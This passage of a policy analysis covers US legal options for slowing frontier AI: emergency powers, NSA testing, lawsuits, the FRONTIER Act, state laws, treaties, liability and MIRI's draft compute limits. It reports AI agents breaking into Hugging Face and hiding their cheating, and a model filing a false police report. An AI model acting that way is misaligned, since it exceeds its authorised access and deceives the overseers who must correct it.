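The dispute shows the risk of using purchasing powers for safety. Without a new law, the government could refuse to buy from developers that don't allow outside inspections, but it can also use those powers to punish a developer for being too cautious. In June, Trump signed a memorandum that lets officials end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy. Neither refusing to buy nor ending contracts can stop a training run at a company willing to lose the government's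 business.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the usual basis for US sanctions. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, the president can use the Act to regulate or block dealings in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest.

A president could probably use the act to stop a foreign company from renting American chips for a training run. It would be much harder to use against an American developer training its own model at home. Government lawyers might point to the developer's foreign investors, or to the danger that foreign spies would steal the model. But if officials feared that the model itself would escape, the threat would come from inside the United States. The act also exempts most "informational materials", and a company might argue that model weights qualify.

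The Supreme Court has taken a narrow view of these powers. In early 2026 it struck down the core of the emergency tariffs Trump had imposed under the same act. Regulating imports is much closer to the act's purpose than regulating domestic research, so courts would presumably be even more sceptical of a halt.

On December 2, 2026, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". As Gioino points out, only the president can formally declare one, and the speech changed no law. Even a presidential declaration would only give access to powers in other statutes, such as the power over foreign property. Sanders was asking Congress to act quickly on his bill to ban superintelligence, which he plans to reintroduce in January.

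In the speech, which Giella quotes, he said that every state would shut down a restaurant whose food made customers sick. Health inspectors can close a restaurant at once because legislatures gave them that power in advance, along with rules about when to use it, but no federal official has a similar power over a training run.

### Voluntary testing and the cryptography request

Trump's main order on frontier AI relies on voluntary cooperation from developers. Signed on June 2, it directs agencies to create a classified set of tests for AI models' hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government early access to those models so it can find and repair weaknesses before release.

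The order also says that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A later president could remove this sentence in a day, but would still need a statute to support a mandatory scheme.

The scheme may be less voluntary in practice than it sounds. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. It also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and it likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. It doesn't name the models or say what would have happened if a company had refused.

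The best-known example involves cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online banking and private messages secure. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on problems that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

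The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to confine any further research to a small team that would work closely with it, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The NSA has since disputed these reports (Maura Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

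In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer "post-quantum" standards. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. But they announced no pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

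Two separate news reports suggest that officials probably asked for some restriction, but nobody has shown that research stopped. Even if the strongest account is accurate, the request covered only one line of research. Officials did not ask the companies to stop building more capable models, which may find the same weaknesses during ordinary testing.

An informal request has advantages in a case like this. Officials can make it the same day, without disclosing their concerns publicly. A public hearing on the weaknesses could have helped attackers find them. The request also needs no legal basis as long as the company is free to refuse.

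How free a company is to refuse a government request depends on what else the government can do to it. Rozenshtein writes that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if his threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. A company that has watched the Pentagon blacklist a competitor may not see the next request as optional. If it complies quietly, no judge will review the request and voters will have little chance to object.

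### Asking a court to stop development

Courts can act even when the president doesn't want to. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and from letting AI independently conduct or direct research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

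Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. It lists other incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. It relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. In a filing two days before the lawsuit, Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

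California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To win a halt, the plaintiffs have to clear several hurdles:

- **They must have lost money or property because of the practices.** California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it held that an organisation can count staff time it spent responding to a threat to its mission, provided the time was separate from the lawsuit.
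- **The practices must be unlawful or unfair.** An unlawful practice is one that breaks some other law. The executives' warnings help to show that they knew of the danger, but building something dangerous is not always illegal. The break-ins are stronger evidence, although computer crime laws usually require someone to have acted knowingly, and OpenAI can say that it didn't know what its agents were doing.
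- **The harm must be likely to continue, and a halt must be a suitable remedy.** For a temporary order before trial, a judge would weigh the plaintiffs' chances of winning and the harm of waiting against the cost to the companies. A judge who was persuaded that OpenAI's test environments were unsafe could order better ones without freezing development at five companies.

California judges can also decline cases like this one if the remedy would require them to set complex economic policy. This is a serious obstacle because the plaintiffs are asking one court to set the pace of a whole industry. As of the day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

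The state's own case is narrower and looks more likely to succeed. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment.

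A public prosecutor suing under this law doesn't have to show lost money, and can ask for penalties as well as an order to remove the danger. A win could force OpenAI to test its models more safely, and other developers might follow to avoid similar lawsuits. But a win would probably not stop OpenAI from training better models, and neither lawsuit can bind a developer in China.

### Whether speed is worth the drawbacks

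Defenders of executive action usually argue that legislation may come too late. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and by then AI agents could be far more capable than today's. The cryptography discoveries are perhaps the best example of the need to act quickly. The companies and officials began discussing them privately in the summer, and by December the NSA had published guidance on replacing vulnerable encryption. Congress would probably have needed longer just to agree on a bill.

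The president who could veto a law would also have to issue the executive order, so executive action is a quick alternative only when the president wants to act and Congress is slow or divided. If the president rejects a slowdown, people who want one have to rely on states, the courts or the companies themselves.

Orders are also easy to reverse. Biden's reporting requirements lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked them. Easy reversal matters less for a short emergency measure, and it limits the damage if the alarm turns out to be false. But it is a serious weakness if safety research needs years of slower development, because companies that expect the next president to lift a limit have a strong reason to prepare for its removal.

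The most persuasive objection to broad powers is that later administrations can use them for their own ends. *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, a Biden-era paper from the National Taxpayers Union, warned that future administrations could restrict AI according to their own policy preferences. It opposed Biden's reporting rules under the Defense Production Act (DPA) as a step towards licensing. Two years after those rules, Hegseth threatened to use a stronger part of the act to remove a company's safety limits. People who want a president to stretch the DPA to halt a training run should expect a later president to use it just as broadly to force one.

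NTU proposes that any new use of the DPA either require quick approval from Congress or expire after a fixed time. The same idea could apply to a halt. A president who learned that a model was about to escape could stop the run at once, but the order would lapse after, say, 60 days unless Congress extended it. This would keep most of the speed of unilateral action and reduce the potential for abuse, but Congress would have to pass a law allowing it before the emergency.

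## Domestic legislation and incentives for companies

Congress can create crimes and provide money by statute, and a president can do neither by signing an order. Congress can require companies to report accidents, fine those that don't, and set up an agency with its own budget. It can also give employees the right to sue an employer who punishes them for reporting a danger. A statute usually outlasts the government that passed it, because repealing it normally takes majorities in both houses of Congress and the president's signature.

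A law still depends on officials who are willing to enforce it. In 2024 Congress banned TikTok from US app stores unless its Chinese owner sold it. The ban took effect in January 2025, but Trump told officials not to enforce it for about a year while he arranged a sale.

### From a bill to an enforceable rule

Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The leading bill on frontier AI is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in the House in July. It has to get through six stages to have any effect.

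1. **Committee.** The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September as still pending. One Democrat had pushed for a committee vote that month, and wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's July break-in, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.
2. **The House floor.** The majority's leaders largely decide which bills get a vote. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).
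3. **The Senate.** Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January, so they will need at least four Republicans. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.
4. **The president.** Trump can veto the bill. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats' House total at 259 or more, so they would be up to 31 votes short there and 11 short in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this obstacle because it favours lighter rules.
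5. **Rules and money.** The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. Congress would also have to fund the work. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, argues that the bill does too little to establish the office that would run the scheme.
6. **Enforcement.** The largest developers would have a year from enactment to publish their safety plans. After that, officials would still have to discover a violation and win in court.

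If Trump signed the bill in March 2027, the first safety plans would be due in March 2028, about 20 months after the bill was introduced. At the rate of progress Bengio and colleagues report, the tasks AI agents can handle would become about seven times as complex over those 20 months. The bill's emergency powers might be usable sooner, since they don't appear to depend on the detailed rules.

### Laws that already apply to frontier developers

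The European Union and California have frontier AI laws in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a similar bill that adds independent audits.

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and protect it from theft. The state laws rely more on disclosure. The table draws on the EU act itself and, for the states' reporting deadlines and fines, on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

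| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Who has the most duties | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| Disclosure | Technical documents for regulators, public summary of training data | Public safety plan, report on each new model | Similar to California |
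| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours |
| Testing | Compulsory, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave | The developer describes its own tests | The developer describes its own tests |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

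For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $1.2 billion. The largest fine for one violation of California's SB 53 would be about $1 million, or roughly 13 minutes of that company's revenue. SB 53 probably works mostly through publicity and the fear of lawsuits. In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety plan, which gives the plan some force but also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep it vague.

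The state laws also leave out some incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that some kinds of event count only if they cause actual harm, such as an injury. As far as anyone knows, the July break-in injured nobody, so it might not have counted as a reportable loss of control. It might have counted as deception, because the agents tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would make any loss of control reportable, even if it hurt nobody.

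Only the European law gives a regulator clear power over a model itself. The European Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But the law mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a US developer keeps for its own research.

### When a government could block a model

In the United States, three proposals would create such a power or ban some models. The FRONTIER Act has bipartisan sponsors. Anthropic circulated a draft among a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on October 16, 2026. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest.

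| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control | A system that can match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity |
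| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Congress, in advance; a new agency enforces the ban |
| What they could stop | Development, release or internal use | Release or use | Development and release |

The FRONTIER Act covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP and adds duties as companies grow. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose critical incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a safety plan and an annual audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a government-licensed auditor. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that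 favours the bill, the audit for large developers checks whether a company follows its plan, while the one by a licensed auditor checks whether its safety practices are good enough.

The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets an unusual standard, under which a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would have to weigh benefits such as faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death, and there is no accepted method for doing so. The text also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms made a dangerous model possible below 10²⁶ FLOP, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

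Under the bill, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only after making a new finding. A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day per violation. These orders would become the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, replacing the improvised use of older emergency powers. This would make the rules clearer but leave fewer options if the Secretary refused to act.

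Anthropic's draft would make it harder to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge, who would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The judge would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of not issuing an order. The evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence, and companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects the evaluators to compete by offering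 the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

The draft is also weaker than what Anthropic asked for in June. According to Quartz (2026), the June framework would have covered models above 10²⁵ FLOP and given the government authority to block or delay dangerous releases. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company would like in law, partly because some of the company's ideas were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that lawmakers treat a circulated bill as a request, and that this one suggests Anthropic would accept too little. Hashim is also critical of the draft, but considers its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than FRONTIER's.

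There is a reasonable argument for involving a judge, since Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic shows how an official might use a blocking power to punish a company. But the FRONTIER Act also provides for court review, after the order instead of before it. Whether review should come before or after depends on which mistake is worse. If the Secretary blocks a safe model, the company loses some weeks of sales, whereas a dangerous model could do irreversible harm before a court rules.

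Both bills require the danger to be imminent, which makes them poor tools for pacing AI development. A training run that might produce an uncontrollable model in eight months would probably not qualify. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, has no such requirement. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set rules. People who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

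The proposed definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one. A system would qualify if someone could easily modify it to match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and some of today's models arguably meet that test. Since the penalty is prison, judges would probably want a more precise definition.

### The dispute over state laws

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. AI companies have an interest in dealing with one set of rules instead of fifty. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defends the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a "patchwork" of state regulation.

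Congress has resisted the broadest proposals to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In June 2026, before the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan released a longer draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on model development for three years.

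Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" (Roll Call, 2026). He objected that the draft would turn existing state standards from a minimum into a maximum. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption clause made it worse than no law.

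The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. The laws it targets include SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. States could still regulate how people use AI, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. This preemption is narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but if it began on enactment, the state duties could end up to a year before the federal ones replaced them.

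Anthropic urged Congress in June not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). The company's October draft bill would have gone further than FRONTIER by also barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Anthropic has since called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

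Preemption makes most sense if the federal law is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces and if officials can update it. States can act faster than Congress, as California and New York did, but a state can't negotiate with China, and a developer can move some of its work elsewhere.

### Laws that wait for other countries

The objection that American limits help China applies to all of these bills, but it might not apply to a conditional statute, which would take effect only once named countries adopt the same limit.

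In the two-country game described earlier, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, each country gets 6 if both hold back and 2.25 if both race. Promises to hold back fail because a country that races alone gets 7. Suppose each country can pass a law that restrains it only while the other is under the same restraint. Each gets 6 if both pass the law, but if either refuses, both race and get 2.25. Neither country loses anything by passing the law, and each gains if the other does too. But this works only if each quickly notices when the other stops complying, since a country that cheats in secret still gets 7.

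If two countries each pass an AI limit that takes effect only once the other's is in force, neither limit ever starts. Drafters can avoid this by making both laws begin on a fixed date after the second country enacts its own. They also have to decide who certifies that the condition has been met. Congress has long given such decisions to the president, and in *Field v. Clark* (1892) the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that depended on his judgement of how other countries treated American goods. But a president who disliked the AI limit could refuse to certify, so Congress might prefer to give the job to a panel or keep it for itself.

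China's legislature rarely acts against the Communist Party's wishes, and its courts do not restrain the Party's leaders. A statute would therefore be weaker evidence that the government would obey its own limit in China than in the United States. The US government would need to look at what Chinese data centres were doing.

Conditional promises may also never take effect. Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, the European Union offered to raise its planned emissions cut from 20% to 30% by 2020 if other rich countries made comparable efforts. The EU never decided that they had met this condition, and its target stayed at 20%.

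A condition can instead depend on domestic action. Sanders' data centre bill, which the U.S. Senate (2026) sent to committee in March, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. It would also restrict chip exports to countries without similar protections. The halt would begin immediately, so it would put pressure on Congress but not protect the United States from falling behind.

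### How the United States approves an international agreement

Conditional laws can work without a formal agreement, but a lasting bargain with China would probably need one. A president can bring the United States into an international agreement in three ways.

- **A treaty with the Senate's consent.** The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all of them vote. Even with every Democrat in favour, a treaty would need 11 Republicans in the new Senate. In 1999 only 48 senators voted for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.
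- **An agreement approved by both houses.** Congress passes an ordinary law approving the deal. The North American Free Trade Agreement got through the Senate this way in 1993 with 61 votes, too few for a treaty. Congress also approved a 1972 nuclear arms agreement with the Soviet Union like this. Outside trade, the law would normally need 60 Senate votes to end debate.
- **An agreement by the president alone.** This is the fastest route, and it works best when existing law already provides all the necessary powers. A president could use it to share information about dangerous models, but not to make training one a crime. A 1961 law also bars a president from agreeing to militarily significant limits on US arms without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers could argue about whether frontier AI counts.

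All three routes require a willing president. The Senate can consent to a treaty, but only the president can ratify it. So a Democratic Congress can't bring the United States into an agreement while Trump opposes it, although it could pass a conditional law if it had enough votes to override his veto.

Even after approval, many treaties have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A limit on training compute would almost certainly need such a law, with penalties for companies.

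That law could also make the limit more durable. President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. President Barack Obama joined the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran without such a vote, and Trump left it in 2018. A domestic statute would remain in force after a president left the treaty, unless Congress had made the statute depend on the treaty.

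### Liability and insurance

Governments can also make dangerous development less profitable without banning it, for example by making companies strictly liable for the harm their models cause. A company then has to pay however careful it was, which gives it a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when even the developer can't explain why a model did something.

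Strict liability works badly for catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company with assets of $20 billion expects to earn $5 billion from a new model that has a 2% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society would be better off without the model. But the company's expected payment is only 2% of $20 billion, or $0.4 billion, so it still expects to come out $4.6 billion ahead.

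The company will also reject precautions that are worthwhile for society. A safety measure that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would save society $5 billion on average, but would save the company only $0.2 billion. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Raising the damages doesn't help, because damages of $20 billion would already bankrupt the company, and in the worst cases there may be no courts or plaintiffs left.

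Compulsory insurance reduces the problem. If the law required the company to carry another $50 billion in cover, a fair premium for a 2% risk would be $1 billion. The safety measure would then save $0.5 billion in premiums as well as the original $0.2 billion. The total of $0.7 billion is much closer to the measure's $1 billion cost, but still falls short. The premium saving also depends on the insurer being able to tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, which nobody can do reliably for frontier AI. Enough cover may not be available either, as Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

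The nuclear industry offers a precedent. Private insurers would not fully cover nuclear accidents, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Operators of large reactors now carry $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all such reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, these two layers provide roughly $16 billion. The act caps the industry's liability at that amount, and Congress decides what to do about any damages above it.

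A shared pool would give AI companies a reason to watch one another, since each would pay for a rival's disaster. The cap on liability weakens that incentive by sparing companies the cost of the largest accidents. Price-Anderson also operates alongside strict licensing, so the safety record of American reactors is not evidence that insurance alone would be enough.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents to make up for damages they could never collect after a catastrophe. In the example above, the company avoids paying for $9.6 billion of the expected harm, which is 2% of the $480 billion it could not pay. If the same recklessness also has a 50% chance of causing a minor incident, a court could add $19.2 billion in punitive damages for that incident, and the company would face roughly the full expected cost. But the Supreme Court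 has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A $19.2 billion penalty for a $100 million incident would be 192 times the compensation, and would probably not survive an appeal.

### Contracts, legal protection and permission to cooperate

Legislators could also require agencies to buy AI only from developers that accept outside inspections. A condition set by law would be public and the same for every supplier, unlike the purchasing decisions in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But the incentive is modest, since Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract was worth 2% of the $10 billion in AI spending that would make a company "very large" under the FRONTIER Act.

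A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets an approved standard. This encourages companies to adopt the standard, but it also removes much of their reason to do better. The FRONTIER Act would give similar protection to its licensed auditors. After a catastrophe, victims could sue an auditor only for deaths or serious injuries that it caused through wilful misconduct. This protection is presumably meant to ensure that someone will take the job. An auditor would still risk losing its licence if it approved a model whose risks turned out to be unacceptable.

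Whistleblower protection costs little and helps with dangers that inspectors can't see. SB 53 already protects some employees. The June federal draft would have protected both employees and contractors who reported "AI violations", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Its wording covered only breaches of federal law, so an employee who thought a legal training run was about to produce an uncontrollable model might have had no protection. The Trahan office's summary of the July bill lists no section on whistleblower protection.

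Antitrust law could prevent AI companies from slowing down together. Rivals that agree to limit their output usually break the Sherman Act of 1890, which allows prison sentences and lets victims sue for three times their losses. A joint pause on training could look like such an agreement. Congress could temporarily exempt joint pauses, provided that officials approve the terms and the companies don't discuss prices. A 1984 law already reduces the penalties for some joint research ventures that notify the government.

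Antitrust relief may be the most useful of these incentives for slowing AI development, because a company that wants to slow down usually worries most about its rivals. It would also be easy to abuse, since the leading developers could use a "safety pause" to protect their position while smaller competitors waited for permission to catch up. It would not restrain companies that refused to join or companies in China.

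### What surveys show about public support

Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said AI and data centres mattered a lot to them. That shows interest in the subject, but not which limits people want.

Earlier surveys of Americans found broad support for national rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. A Future of Life Institute survey that autumn found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until someone proved it safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

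Measured support for a pause on AI development varies noticeably with the wording of the question. In 2023 the polling company YouGov told people that technology leaders had called for a worldwide pause, then asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Between 58% and 61% said yes, depending on the version of the question. The research group Rethink Priorities used its own wording and estimated support at 51%, with 25% opposed.

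International limits also appear popular. In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave more than 3,600 registered voters arguments for and against several policies. Roughly three in four then favoured working to create an international agency to regulate large AI projects. This is better evidence than a quick poll because the voters had first heard the opposing case. But such an agency could do anything from setting shared standards to banning large training runs.

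None of these questions covered whether people would accept a national limit if China refused to adopt one. The 2023 question described the pause as worldwide, so some supporters may have assumed that everyone would stop. A more useful survey would have separate questions about a limit on American companies alone, a conditional limit and a treaty, and would include the likely downsides of each.

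## What a treaty would forbid, and when it would end

An international agency for AI could enforce anything from shared safety standards to a ban on new frontier models. The most detailed proposal, MIRI's draft treaty, comes close to a ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give its full text, with commentary on its fifteen articles, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop progress towards superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. People could still use the AI they already have.

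### Limits on training runs

Under the draft, anyone could train a model using less than 10²² FLOP without permission. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to report its plans in advance, give officials access to the code and training data, and use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing before it started. An American company training a model the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would therefore need a Chinese inspector's written approval. Larger runs would be illegal, except for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

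| Model | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | A new run of this size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | Illegal |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | Illegal |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | Illegal |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Above 10²⁵ | Illegal |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Illegal |

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. These would stay legal, partly because the weights of many are public. But a state can stop a company from making large changes to an old model, so the draft limits further training on existing models to 10²³ FLOP.

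Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They set the compute limit low because they don't know where danger begins and think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the same reason. A low limit also leaves a margin for better algorithms, which by one estimate cut the compute needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. If that trend has continued since mid-2025, a 10²⁴ FLOP training run today would produce a model about as capable as gpt-oss-120B.

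No compute limit can cover every possibility. A commenter on MIRI's post thought it possible that 10²⁰ FLOP would be enough for superintelligence. One H100 running at full speed could perform that many operations in about 28 hours. The commenter concluded that governments need a plan that doesn't depend on enforcing a limit that low.

### Limits on chips

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours. Sixteen would need about two years, assuming they run at low precision and half their maximum speed. The draft therefore requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility.

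Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Large data centres would stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to register all these clusters. That looks optimistic, since Scher and colleagues' own timetable allows two years for finding those with fewer than 100 chips.

Officials would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and would normally block sales to countries outside the treaty. The treaty's governing council could cap how many AI chips factories make each year, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave.

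Letting countries keep their chips shortens breakout time, the time a state that abandons the agreement needs to build what the agreement forbids. A government that expelled the inspectors could begin an illegal training run almost at once. If the world had dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, the same government might need a decade or more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is a serious drawback, but they accept it because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and believe inspectors could detect cheating.

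### Limits on research

If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall by two-thirds every year to give the same protection. Within three years it would be below one H100, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

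The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread a training run across many small sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Officials would monitor some of this work and prohibit the rest. States could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

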